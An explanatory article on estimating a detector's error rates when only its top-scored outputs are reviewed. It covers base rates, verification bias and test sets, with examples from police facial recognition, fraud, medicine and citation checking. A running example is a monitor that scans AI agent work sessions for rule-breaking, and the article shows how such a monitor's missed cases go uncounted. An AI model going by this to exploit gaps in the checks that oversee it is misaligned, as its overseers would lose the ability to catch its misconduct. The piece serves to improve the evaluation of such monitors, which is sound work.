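# Measuring the error rates of a deployed detector when most of its outputs are never checked

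## Detectors, error rates and selective checking

A detector is a model that scores each item in a stream by how likely it is to be what someone is looking for. Banks run detectors on card payments to find fraud, hospitals run them on scans to find tumours, and police forces run them on faces in a crowd. AI companies run them on chatbot conversations and on the work sessions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as writing code with little supervision. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every item whose score reaches it. A flag can be wrong, and somebody has to review the item to learn what it really is. For example, an employee reads the conversation, a doctor takes a biopsy, or an officer compares the face with a photograph.

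Operators usually review only a small share of the items their detectors score, mostly those with the highest scores. This makes it hard to estimate how often a detector is wrong, because nobody has checked most of the items needed for the estimate.

Live facial recognition is a detector that uses cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains that the software turns each face into a numerical template and computes its similarity to the templates of wanted people. Some police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and disregard lower scores. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the London force's log of its camera operations, lists a threshold of 0.64 for deployments in January 2026. Raising the threshold reduces wrong alerts but lets more wanted people pass unnoticed.

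### The four outcomes

Every item is either truly positive or harmless, and the detector either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. A true positive is a positive item that the detector flags, and a false positive is a harmless item that it flags. A false negative is a positive item that it doesn't flag, and a true negative is a harmless item that it doesn't flag.

These counts give three rates. Recall is the share of all positive items that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value", and they usually report "specificity", which is one minus the false-positive rate.

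Suppose a company's detector scores 1,000,000 agent sessions, of which 1,000 are bad, meaning that the agent seriously broke the rules. The company's staff have time to review only 1,000 sessions, so they choose the ones with the highest scores.

| Score band | Sessions | Bad | Harmless | Flagged | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | yes | yes |
| Middle | 9,000 | 250 | 8,750 | yes | no |
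| Low | 990,000 | 150 | 989,850 | no | no |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The true rates can be calculated directly from the whole table, although nobody at the company can see it. The detector flags 10,000 sessions and 850 of those are bad, so precision is 8.5%. It flags 850 of the 1,000 bad sessions, so recall is 85%. It also flags 9,150 of the 999,000 harmless sessions, for a false-positive rate of 0.92%. Whether that makes it a good detector depends on what happens when a session is flagged. The 9,150 false flags do very little harm if each one only saves a log for later, but a lot if each one suspends a customer's account.

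### Four figures with one name

People use "false-positive rate", "false alarm rate" and "error rate" for at least four different fractions. All four have false positives in the numerator but differ in the denominator. The numerator in the last row is also smaller, because it counts only the false positives that reviewers identified.

| False positives divided by | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
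| all harmless items | 9,150 ÷ 999,000 | 0.92% |
| all items scanned | 9,150 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.915% |
| all flagged items (one minus precision) | 9,150 ÷ 10,000 | 91.5% |
| reviewed items | 400 ÷ 1,000 | 40% |

Only the top row is the false-positive rate in the strict sense. The second row has almost the same value when positives are rare, because nearly everything scanned is harmless. The other two rows measure how far to trust a flag.

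Police forces have published several of these figures, which differ greatly depending on whether wrong alerts are divided by alerts or by faces scanned. POST reported that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, and gave the rate of false positives as 0.0003%. The ten wrong alerts are 0.48% of all alerts, but the force divided them by the number of faces scanned, which the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) puts at more than three million. Western Australia Police also divided by scans after a five-month trial with 1,380,882 scans and nine incorrect alerts. They put the error rate at 0.00065%, and the group Civil Liberties Australia disputed the calculation, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) divides the same nine errors by the trial's 292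 alerts, which gives 3.08%.

Both numbers are calculated correctly, but they suit different people. Someone who is on no watchlist and walks past the camera wants to know the chance of a wrong alert, and dividing false alerts by faces scanned comes close to giving it. An officer about to stop somebody needs the share of alerts that are wrong, which can be very different. British Transport Police began a trial at London stations in February 2026. By June the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One in 330,000 is 0.0003%, the same figure that the Metropolitan Police reported, even though the only alert was wrong. A single alert is far too few to estimate precision. More scanning then lowered the per-face rate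 further. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, put the total at more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

The last two rows of the table are nearly the same for the Metropolitan Police because, according to the force, trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. Some alerts still remain unconfirmed, and the force's log lists them in a separate column. For one deployment in Hammersmith in January 2026, the log shows eight alerts, seven confirmed as true and one entered as true but unconfirmed, and a false alert rate of 0%.

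Researchers also mix the terms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), a much-cited paper on software that looks for break-ins to computer systems, defines the false alarm rate as the probability that harmless activity sets off an alarm. Soon afterwards it uses the same term for a share of alarms, in the phrase "a 50% false alarm rate of a total 100 alarms". According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still had no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate entails.

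### The base rate

How can a detector wrongly flag fewer than 1% of harmless sessions and still be wrong about 91.5% of its flags? The reason is the base rate, the share of all items that are truly positive. In the example it is 0.1%, so there are 999 harmless sessions for every bad one, and a tiny fraction of a huge group outnumbers most of a small group. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, and precision follows from Bayes' theorem:

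precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

With b = 0.001, r = 0.85 and f = 0.00916, this gives a precision of 8.5%. With the same r and f, precision rises to 91% at a base rate of one in ten and falls to 0.9% at one in ten thousand. Precision measured on a test set that is half positives is therefore a very poor guide to precision on a stream in which positives are rare. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare events, but warns that both can mislead when the sample contains too many positives. It also advises researchers to discuss false positives in relation to the base rate of harmless items, so that readers can see how much work the false flags would create.

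Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, used for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-positive rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Recall has much less effect on precision. At the lower false-positive rate, cutting recall from 100% to 70% only lowers precision from 66% to 58%.

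The installation has one security officer, who probably has other duties. Axelsson worries that an officer who keeps getting false alarms will learn to ignore all alarms, including real ones. Axelsson had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this, and drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants.

By the same arithmetic, the share of unflagged items that are harmless gives almost no information about how many bad items get through. In the running example, 99.985% of the unflagged sessions are harmless, but 99.9% would still be harmless if the detector flagged nothing at all. Axelsson found the same pattern in intrusion detection, where the probability that an unflagged item is harmless stays close to 100% whatever the recall.

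### Why operators check so few items

Staff time is the most common limit on checking. If a review takes ten minutes, the company in the example spends 167 hours on its 1,000 reviews. Reviewing every flag would take ten times as long, and reviewing all the sessions would take one person roughly ninety years of full-time work. Real volumes are often larger. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in 2026 that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months, and that staff reviewed the moderate-severity alerts triggered by about 1,000 of them. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes a similar limit at banks, where investigators are so few that they can check only some of the alerts, while the much larger set of payments without an alert could be fraudulent or genuine. Checking payments in that larger set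 also takes staff time. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, points out that each check of a payment the system would otherwise have handled automatically uses a review that an analyst could have done elsewhere.

In medicine the review itself can harm the patient. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) as a typical case. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so little is known about cancer in the men below it. It would be hard to justify biopsies on thousands of apparently healthy men just to better estimate the test's error rates.

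Deleting data to protect the public's privacy can also prevent a police force from counting the wanted people its detector misses. British Transport Police immediately delete the images and biometric data of everyone who doesn't trigger an alert. They keep the ordinary camera footage for 31 days, during which someone could in principle search it for wanted people the system missed. Western Australia Police likewise said that they immediately deleted the images of people not on their list. In practice, police rely on the detector to identify who is on the list, so when it misses a wanted person, that person's images are deleted along with everyone else's.

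### What the reviewed items suggest

Return to the company with its 1,000 reviews. Its staff found 600 bad sessions and 400 harmless ones, and they know nothing else for certain. If they calculate the detector's rates from what they have, they get this:

| | Truth | From reviewed sessions only |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8.5% | 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60% |
| Recall | 85% | 600 ÷ 600 = 100% |
| False-positive rate | 0.92% | 400 ÷ 400 = 100% |

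The recall of 100% is an artefact. Staff reviewed only flagged sessions, so the detector flagged every bad session they know about, and recall would come out at 100% for any detector. The false-positive rate of 100% is an artefact too, since every harmless session they know about is a false alarm. That rate is so implausible that the company would probably discard it and instead divide the 400 known false alarms by all 999,000 harmless sessions. (It can't know that total exactly, but when bad sessions are rare, the number of sessions scanned is close enough.) The result, 0.04%, looks believable but is about 23 times too low.

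Two of these numbers, the 60% precision and the 0.04% false-positive rate, would be correct if the company raised its threshold so that only the high band counted as flagged. Recall would then be 60%, because the other 400 bad sessions would fall below the threshold. The mistake is to combine the precision at the higher threshold with the coverage at the lower one.

Statisticians use the term verification bias for the error in an estimated rate that arises when the detector's own output determines which items people review. It is also called referral bias or work-up bias (*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, 2023). In the standard medical case, only patients with a positive test get the definitive examination, so sensitivity comes out too high and specificity too low (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, 2021). This is the source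 of the 100% and 100% in the table above. If the analyst instead counts all the unreviewed items as harmless, the false-positive rate comes out too low. To tell which way a published rate is biased, a reader therefore has to know what the analyst did with the unreviewed items.

Selective checking does not always bias precision. In the standard medical case, doctors examine every patient who tests positive, so the measured precision is correct. The company's 60% is too high because its staff reviewed only the top tenth of the flags, where bad sessions are most concentrated.

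Verification bias is common, and researchers often miss it in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them, and another of 112 studies in major medical journals that found the bias in 54%. Those reviews are old, but the problem also affects newer tools. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* (2026) reports that it was the most frequent source of bias in research on AI reading of thyroid ultrasound. Tissue results generally exist only for lumps that surgeons removed, so the studies leave out lumps that doctors merely watched, which are probably more often benign.

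### Where the errors are

In the example, the middle band, where nobody reviewed the flags, contains 8,750 of the 9,150 false positives (96%) and 250 bad sessions that the detector found. Recall is 85% if a flag counts as a catch, but reviewers see only 60% of the bad sessions. Which figure matters more depends on what happens to an unreviewed flag. If the company blocks those sessions automatically, it stops the 250 bad ones and wrongly interrupts 8,750 others. If it does nothing, flagging the 250 has no effect.

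Unreviewed flags can also be mostly correct. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a fraud detector that flagged 466 users on one day, of whom 81 were known fraudsters, for an apparent precision of 17%. A check of 20 of the other 385 accounts found that all 20 were fraudulent, and the paper puts the true precision at 87% or more. The detector had looked poor because accounts whose fraud labels had not yet arrived were counted as false positives. In the agent example, assuming that the unreviewed flags resemble the reviewed ones has the opposite effect and makes a poor detector look good.

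The 150 missed sessions are in the low band, where one session in 6,600 is bad, so a reviewer picking sessions there at random would usually read thousands before finding one. The company's 1,000 reviews contain no information about them, because reviewers would have seen the same 600 bad and 400 harmless sessions even if the low band had held 10,000 bad ones. Recall would then have been below 8%. In some fields, a missed case comes to light without any review, as when a customer reports a strange payment to the bank. That can take days, and some customers rarely check their statements.

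## Tests with cases whose answer is already known

The company in the example can't work out its recall or false-positive rate from the 1,000 sessions its staff reviewed. It can estimate both, without reviewing any live sessions, by running the detector on sessions it already knows to be bad or harmless. Suppose it collects 200 bad sessions and 10,000 harmless ones, and the detector flags 170 of the bad and 92 of the harmless. The estimated recall is 170 ÷ 200, or 85%, and the estimated false-positive rate is 92 ÷ 10,000, or 0.92%. Both match the true rates in the table.

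The share of bad sessions in the test set doesn't affect these two rates, because each is calculated within one class. The company can therefore include as many bad sessions as it can find or write, which helps a lot when they are rare. The share does affect precision, which is 65% in this test (170 of the 262 flags are right) but 8.5% in the live stream.

### From test results to live precision

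To predict live precision, the company puts the tested recall and false-positive rate into the earlier formula for precision, along with the live base rate. The same formula is simpler in odds:

odds that a flag is right = odds that an item is positive × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

The test results affect the precision estimate only through the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. In the example, that ratio is about 92 and the odds that a session is bad are 1 to 999. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 11 that a flag is right.

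The base rate has to come from somewhere else. In principle the company could work it out from the share of live sessions that the detector flags, because the flag rate is a mixture of the two tested rates:

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Estimating the share of bad sessions from the live flag rate rarely works when bad sessions are rare. With 92 false flags in 10,000 harmless cases, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.75% to 1.13%. The live flag rate is 1.00%, so bad sessions could make up between 0% and about 0.3% of the stream. Researchers therefore usually assume one or more base rates and show the precision each would give.

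*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests programs that check the reference lists of scientific papers, using references already known to be real or fake. Language models sometimes invent references, and conferences have started to screen submissions for them. Kim and colleagues took real references from DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and made most of the fake ones by altering real entries or having a language model invent them. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, flagged 83.7% of the fakes in the main test set and 41.1% of the real references. Just over half of the references in that set are fake, so about 71% of GPT-5.1's flags were right. If 2% were fake, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, 4.0% of its flags would be right.

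| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| Lookup of each reference's identifier | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |

The identifier lookup has the lowest false-positive rate in the table, but it catches so few fakes that its precision is lower than Opus 4.7's. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision but misses more than half of the fakes. A conference with few reviewers might still prefer it, but a conference whose priority is to avoid missing fakes would not.

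The assumed 2% may well be too high. Kim and colleagues report that the company GPTZero found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. That is 1.1% of papers, and the share of references must be much lower, since even an affected paper has many references and most of them are real. Submissions may contain more fakes than accepted papers, but if the true base rate were 0.5%, only 1% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right.

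Small test sets also make low false-positive rates hard to estimate. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. The test set has 2,332 messages and conversations written by language models, about half of them harmful. On English text, the service flagged between 84.9% and 94.1% of the harmful cases, depending on the category, and between 0% and 4.3% of the harmless ones. It flagged no harmless cases in three of the six categories. With a false-positive rate of zero, the formula gives a precision of 100% at any base rate, but 115 to 118 harmless cases per category are far too few to support that conclusion.

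Tuzhykov therefore calculated precision from the unfavourable ends of the two 95% confidence intervals, the lower end for recall and the upper end for the false-positive rate. For gambling harm these are 78.1% and 3.2%, which give a precision of at least 20% if one message in a hundred is harmful and at least 73% if one in ten is. For social engineering, where the service did flag some harmless messages, precision is at least 8.3% if one message in a hundred is harmful. This method is more cautious than a 95% interval for precision itself, but it keeps an operator from relying on a false-positive rate of zero measured on a small sample. In the agent example it lowers precision only from 8.5% to 6.6%, because the company tested 10,000 harmless sessions.

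(The vendor of Tuteliq Detect engaged the company that funded the study and supplied free access to the service. Tuzhykov reports that the vendor could correct factual errors in the manuscript but had no editorial control.)

### Spectrum bias

The rates measured in a test apply to live use only if the test cases in each class resemble the live ones. Recall is an average over easy and hard positives, and the false-positive rate is an average over harmless items, some of which look much more like positives than others. If the test mixes these in different proportions from live use, both rates will be wrong.

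Suppose that 900,000 of the harmless sessions are routine, and the detector flags 900 of them. The other 99,000 contain something that looks like rule-breaking, such as an agent deleting files with permission, and the detector flags 8,250 of those. Of the bad sessions, 700 are blatant, with 665 flagged, and 300 are subtle, with 185 flagged. These numbers add up to the totals in the original table. If the company tests only on blatant and routine sessions, it will measure a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and expect a precision of 49%. In live use, the detector has a recall of 85%, a false-positive rate of 0.92% and a precision of 8.5%.

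Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. A diagnostic test tends to look excellent when they try it on patients with advanced disease and healthy volunteers, and worse in a clinic where many patients have early disease or another illness with similar symptoms. Adding more cases of the same kind won't correct the bias, because it comes from the choice of cases.

Tuzhykov's results show how much the choice of test cases can affect the measured error rates. Across all languages, the service caught 95.1% of messages written by a perpetrator but only 63.6% of third-party reports that harm was going on, though he sent the reports without the settings that the service offers for them. Most of the harmful cases were perpetrators' messages, so a platform that relies on reports from bystanders should expect a recall well below the test's average. Tuzhykov also made harmless near-copies of some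 harmful messages by changing only the harmful part, and the service flagged 5.8% of these copies. It flagged none of the 358 educational texts, accounts of past incidents and unrelated everyday messages, so a test with only those as negatives would have given a false-positive rate of zero.

Hard negatives can also make a detector look worse than it is. A platform where people mostly discuss homework will probably have fewer false flags than Tuzhykov found, while one where they mostly discuss money or dating could have more than an ordinary platform. A test built from hard negatives is therefore good for finding weaknesses, but its false-positive rate does not predict the rate on any particular stream.

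Some test sets have almost no negatives. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish benchmark of harmful prompts in which 97% of the items count as crime. A program that labelled every item as crime would score 0.910 out of 1 on a common measure that combines precision and recall. When Górski and colleagues chose their own detector's thresholds on this benchmark, the detector flagged every safe text as crime. They had to choose the thresholds again with safe text included, and the detector then caught fewer of the benchmark's harmful prompts.

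Artificial test cases raise the same concern, because whoever writes them may leave traces that make them easy to classify. Language models from three companies wrote the cases for SITO. Recall was 93.6% on those by Anthropic's Claude, 89.5% on those by Google's Gemini and 67.9% on those by Alibaba's Qwen, which Tuzhykov had held back as a check. The Qwen sample has only 28 harmful cases, but a gap this large from Claude is unlikely to be due to chance. Similar doubts apply to agent monitors that developers test on synthetic transcripts, and to chatbot classifiers whose thresholds come from public chat data.

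Finally, the test has to use the deployed detector. This is hard to ensure when the detector is a language model that another company hosts and updates. Kim and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 7.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, under the same model name. They also varied the wording of the instructions for four models, and this alone changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Tuzhykov sent the same 2,332 cases to the same release three times, and 3.2% of the cases did not get the same decision all three times.

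### The area under the ROC curve

Many papers summarise a detector with the area under its ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, a single number that doesn't depend on any threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, both of which rise as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

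Two detectors can both have an area of 0.99, close to the perfect score of 1, and still give reviewers very different results. Suppose detector A scores 1% of harmless items above every positive and the rest below every positive. Detector B ranks 98% of positives above every harmless item and scatters the remaining 2% at random among the harmless ones. In the example stream, detector A puts 9,990 harmless sessions at the top of the list, so the company's staff would review their 1,000 sessions and find no bad ones. With detector B, the top 980 sessions would all be bad.

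The area under the ROC curve counts every false-positive rate from 0 to 100% equally. An operator looking for something rare can use only the far left of the curve, often where the false-positive rate is below 1%, and that part contributes almost nothing to the total area. Recall at a few fixed, low false-positive rates, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, is more informative. In the example, the company could report that it catches 85% of bad sessions at a false-positive rate of 0.92%, and 60% at 0.04%.

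The area also doesn't show whether the operator chose a sensible threshold. For gambling harm, SITO's English cases gave an area of 1.000, so some threshold would have caught every harmful case with no false flags. The service still missed 14.4% of them because of the rule that turned its scores into recommended actions.

### Known negatives and detectors of AI-written text

Measuring a very low false-positive rate takes many harmless cases. With the method Tuzhykov used, researchers need about 380 harmless cases with no false flags to show that the rate is below 1%, nearly 4,000 to show that it is below 0.1%, and over 38,000 for 0.01%. Labelling that many by hand is expensive. Using items whose origin already guarantees that they are harmless costs much less.

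Tests with known answers are useful for the detectors that teachers use to find essays written by a chatbot, because reading an essay closely often doesn't settle who wrote it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a person almost certainly wrote any essay handed in some years earlier. A university with an archive of such essays can run the detector on them and count every flag as a false positive, without any reviewers.

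Vendors commonly advertise false-positive rates of 1% or less. Even if the true rate is 1%, a university that scans 50,000 honestly written essays a year will wrongly flag about 500 of them. The rate may also be much higher than average for some students, such as those who write in a second language, so the university would need to count the flags separately for each group.

Old essays have weaknesses as test cases too. They can't be used to measure recall, which requires essays known to be AI-written. They may be unusually easy for the detector if the vendor trained it on similar essays. Students also now use software to correct grammar or translate, which could make their honest work look more like a chatbot's than old essays do.

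The age of the known negatives can have a large effect on a citation checker's measured error rate. The real references in HALLMARK's main test set are known negatives, almost all from 2021 to 2023. When Kim and colleagues switched to real papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. Many of the language models tended to flag papers published after their training data ended. Two newer Anthropic models stayed at 12.0% and 7.3%, but Kim and colleagues couldn't rule out that these models had seen the papers in training. The references a conference screens are mostly recent, so the older negatives make many checkers look better than they would be in use.

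### Planted positives and live facial recognition

Stored test cases can leave out live conditions such as poor light or a dense crowd. An operator can avoid this by planting known positives in the live stream. For facial recognition, researchers put volunteers on the watchlist, have them walk past the deployed cameras among the public, and count how many set off an alert.

The University of Cambridge ran a test like this for Essex Police, in the east of England. According to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, 188 actors walked past cameras that officers operated from marked vans in Chelmsford. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the force's threshold of 55. False matches were very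 rare.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a UK measurement institute, also tested the force's system and got a much better result. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives a recall of 89% and a false-positive rate of 0.017%, or one face in 5,700, with a watchlist of 18,000 images. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force's summary of both studies, says that NPL used the same operational footage as in its 2022 tests for two other forces. Both studies found that conditions on site affected how many people the system identified, but the tests differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap to those conditions alone. For a van in Chelmsford, the 50.7% is probably the better guide, because the researchers measured it there.

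The studies also differed on whether recall varied between groups of people. In both, the system identified Black men more often than anyone else, but the difference was statistically significant only in the Cambridge study. Essex Police paused their deployments after receiving the Cambridge results and started again in April 2026.

Nobody could have calculated the 50.7% from the force's ordinary records. In its first 38 deployments, up to February 2025, the system made 383,356 match attempts and raised 61 alerts, one of them wrong, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025). If recall was also about 51% in those deployments, the 60 correct alerts imply that roughly 118 people on the watchlist walked past and the system missed about 58 of them. This estimate is rough because wanted people, unlike actors asked to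 walk past, may turn round or look away when they see a marked van.

False-positive rates also transferred badly. After the restart, the system scanned 353,000 faces with no false match, according to a company announcement reported by Biometric Update. At NPL's rate of one in 5,700, there would have been about 62. The size of the watchlist is a likely reason, since the software compares each face with every image on the list, so a longer list creates more chances for a false match. NPL's figure is for 18,000 images, whereas the watchlists for the first 38 deployments had 1,322 identities in total.

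### Wrong alerts per face and per alert

Here are the Essex figures beside those of the three forces discussed earlier:

| Force and period | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong | Wrong per face | Wrong per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Essex, to February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |
| Western Australia, June–October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
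| British Transport Police, February–June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The rates per face are all within about a factor of two of each other, while the rates per alert range from 0.5% to 100%. A force's rate per alert is its rate per face multiplied by the number of faces scanned for each alert, which was 4,729 in Western Australia. When a crowd contains fewer wanted people, the system scans more faces for each alert, so the two rates differ more.

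This can vary within one trial. At the Perth Royal Show, a large annual fair, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, or one per 14,917 faces, according to Western Australia Police's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). If the show had the same rate of wrong alerts per face as the whole trial, about one in ten of its alerts would have been wrong, three times the share for the whole trial.

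The 0.00065% that Western Australia Police present as a sign of "a high level of system accuracy" does not reflect how many people on the list the system missed, since a system that never raised an alert would score 0%. The published results include no estimate of that number. The force instead cites tests of the algorithm by NPL and a US standards institute, but the two Essex results differ so much that tests done elsewhere are weak evidence about recall on the streets of Perth. Each of the nine wrong alerts led to an interaction with officers but to no arrest or complaint, according to the police commissioner, as Bot Mutiny reports.

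How demanding a standard is also depends on its denominator. Essex Police cite a national requirement of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned. In the force's first 38 deployments, a system just inside that limit could have produced about 380 false alerts alongside the 60 correct ones, so 86% of its alerts would have been wrong. The share of wrong alerts in the Metropolitan Police's early trials was close to that. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reports that University of Essex academics attended six of the trials and found that only eight of 42 matches were correct. The Metropolitan Police, which had commissioned the research, attacked the findings.

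Even the newest operational counts are too small to compare error rates between ethnic groups reliably. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC. The force called the imbalance statistically insignificant and the sample very small. Ten errors are enough to show that the overall rate per face is low, but the ratio of rates between ethnic groups is very uncertain, and calculating it requires knowing the ethnic make-up of everyone scanned.

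## What can be calculated when only flagged outputs are reviewed

A test set may not resemble the live stream. The company's 1,000 reviewed sessions come from the live stream, but they are the highest-scoring ones. The company can use them to calculate some error rates exactly and put limits on others, but it can't calculate recall from them.

### Precision and counts per item scanned

The company's staff found 600 bad sessions and 400 harmless ones. If their verdicts are right, precision above that cut-off score is 60%, with no correction needed. The company also knows how many sessions the detector scored, so it can report 600 bad sessions found and 400 false flags per million scanned.

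Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, proposes these two counts for medical studies in which nobody who tests negative gets the definitive examination. Broemeling calls them the detection probability and the false referral probability. They are related to recall and the false-positive rate as follows:

true positives per item scanned = base rate × recall

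false positives per item scanned = (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

The company knows the left side of the first equation but neither number on the right. Finding 600 bad sessions per million could mean that one session in 1,000 is bad and staff find 60% of them, or that one in 100 is bad and they find 6%. The second equation is easier to use because bad sessions are rare, so the 400 false flags per million sessions are very close to the false-positive rate at the higher threshold.

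At the lower threshold, the detector flags 10,000 sessions, 9,000 of which are unreviewed. Anywhere from none to all of those 9,000 could be bad, so the company knows only that precision is between 6% and 96%. If bad sessions become less common as scores fall, as they do with most useful detectors, precision can't be above 60%. The true value of 8.5% is near the bottom of the remaining range, 6% to 60%.

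High precision among the reviewed flags does not show that recall is high. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a language model that labelled job postings as remote or not, for a statistical analysis of pay. About 95% of the "remote" labels were right, judging by the text of the postings. A researcher who read only a sample of the postings with that label would have found few errors. The errors that harmed the analysis were remote postings that the model had failed to label, and none of those would have been in the sample.

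### An upper limit on the false-positive rate

The company can put a limit on the false-positive rate at the lower threshold without reviewing any of the 9,000 flags in the middle band. Every flag is either a true positive or a false one, so:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

The first term on the right can't be negative. Leaving it out and dividing by one minus the base rate gives an upper limit:

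false-positive rate ≤ flag rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

In the example, this limit is 1% ÷ 0.999, or 1.001%, and the true rate is 0.916%. The company doesn't need an exact base rate to calculate it. If it knew only that fewer than 1% of sessions are bad, the limit would rise to 1.01%.

The limit is close to the true rate because bad sessions are rare. Even if the detector flagged all 1,000 of them, they would be only a tenth of its 10,000 flags, so at least nine tenths of the flags must be false. In general, the limit is too high by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − precision). This factor is 1.09 at the lower threshold, where precision is 8.5%. If only the top 1,000 sessions counted as flagged, precision would be 60% and the limit would be 2.5 times the true rate. But the company has reviewed all of those sessions, so it doesn't need the limit at that threshold.

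At the lower threshold, the reviews reduce the upper limit on the false-positive rate to 0.941%, because staff know that 600 of the 10,000 flags are right and so at most 9,400 are false. If the company also had a good outside estimate that 1,000 sessions are bad, at least 9,000 flags would be false, and the false-positive rate would be between 0.901% and 0.941%.

None of this puts a limit on the number of missed cases. A program that flagged 1% of sessions at random would have the same flag rate, and so the same upper limit of 1.001%, but it would catch only 1% of the bad sessions.

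Essex Police's system would have met the national limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces in the first 38 deployments even if all 61 alerts had been wrong.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

Doctors sometimes examine a few of the patients who test negative, and researchers can use those results to correct the measured rates. Begg and Greenes published the best-known method in 1983. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) illustrates the problem with 1,000 imaginary people, 100 of whom are ill. The test is positive for 80 of the ill and 90 of the healthy. Doctors examine all 170 people who test positive but only 83 of the 830 who test negative, and find that two of those 83 are ill.

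An analyst who uses only the examined people gets a recall of 80 ÷ 82, or 98%, when the true recall is 80%, and a false-positive rate of 90 ÷ 171, or 53%, when the true rate is 10%. Both estimates are too high because the doctors examined every positive but only a tenth of the negatives.

Begg and Greenes correct this by scaling each group of examined people up to the size of the group it came from:

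positives that the test caught = all who tested positive × share ill among those examined

positives that the test missed = all who tested negative × share ill among those examined

recall = caught ÷ (caught + missed)

In Alonzo's example, scaling gives 170 × 80/170 = 80 cases caught and 830 × 2/83 = 20 missed, so the corrected recall is 80%. The same scaling for healthy people gives 90 false positives and 810 true negatives, so the corrected false-positive rate is 10%. Precision is 47% with or without the correction, because it depends only on the people who tested positive.

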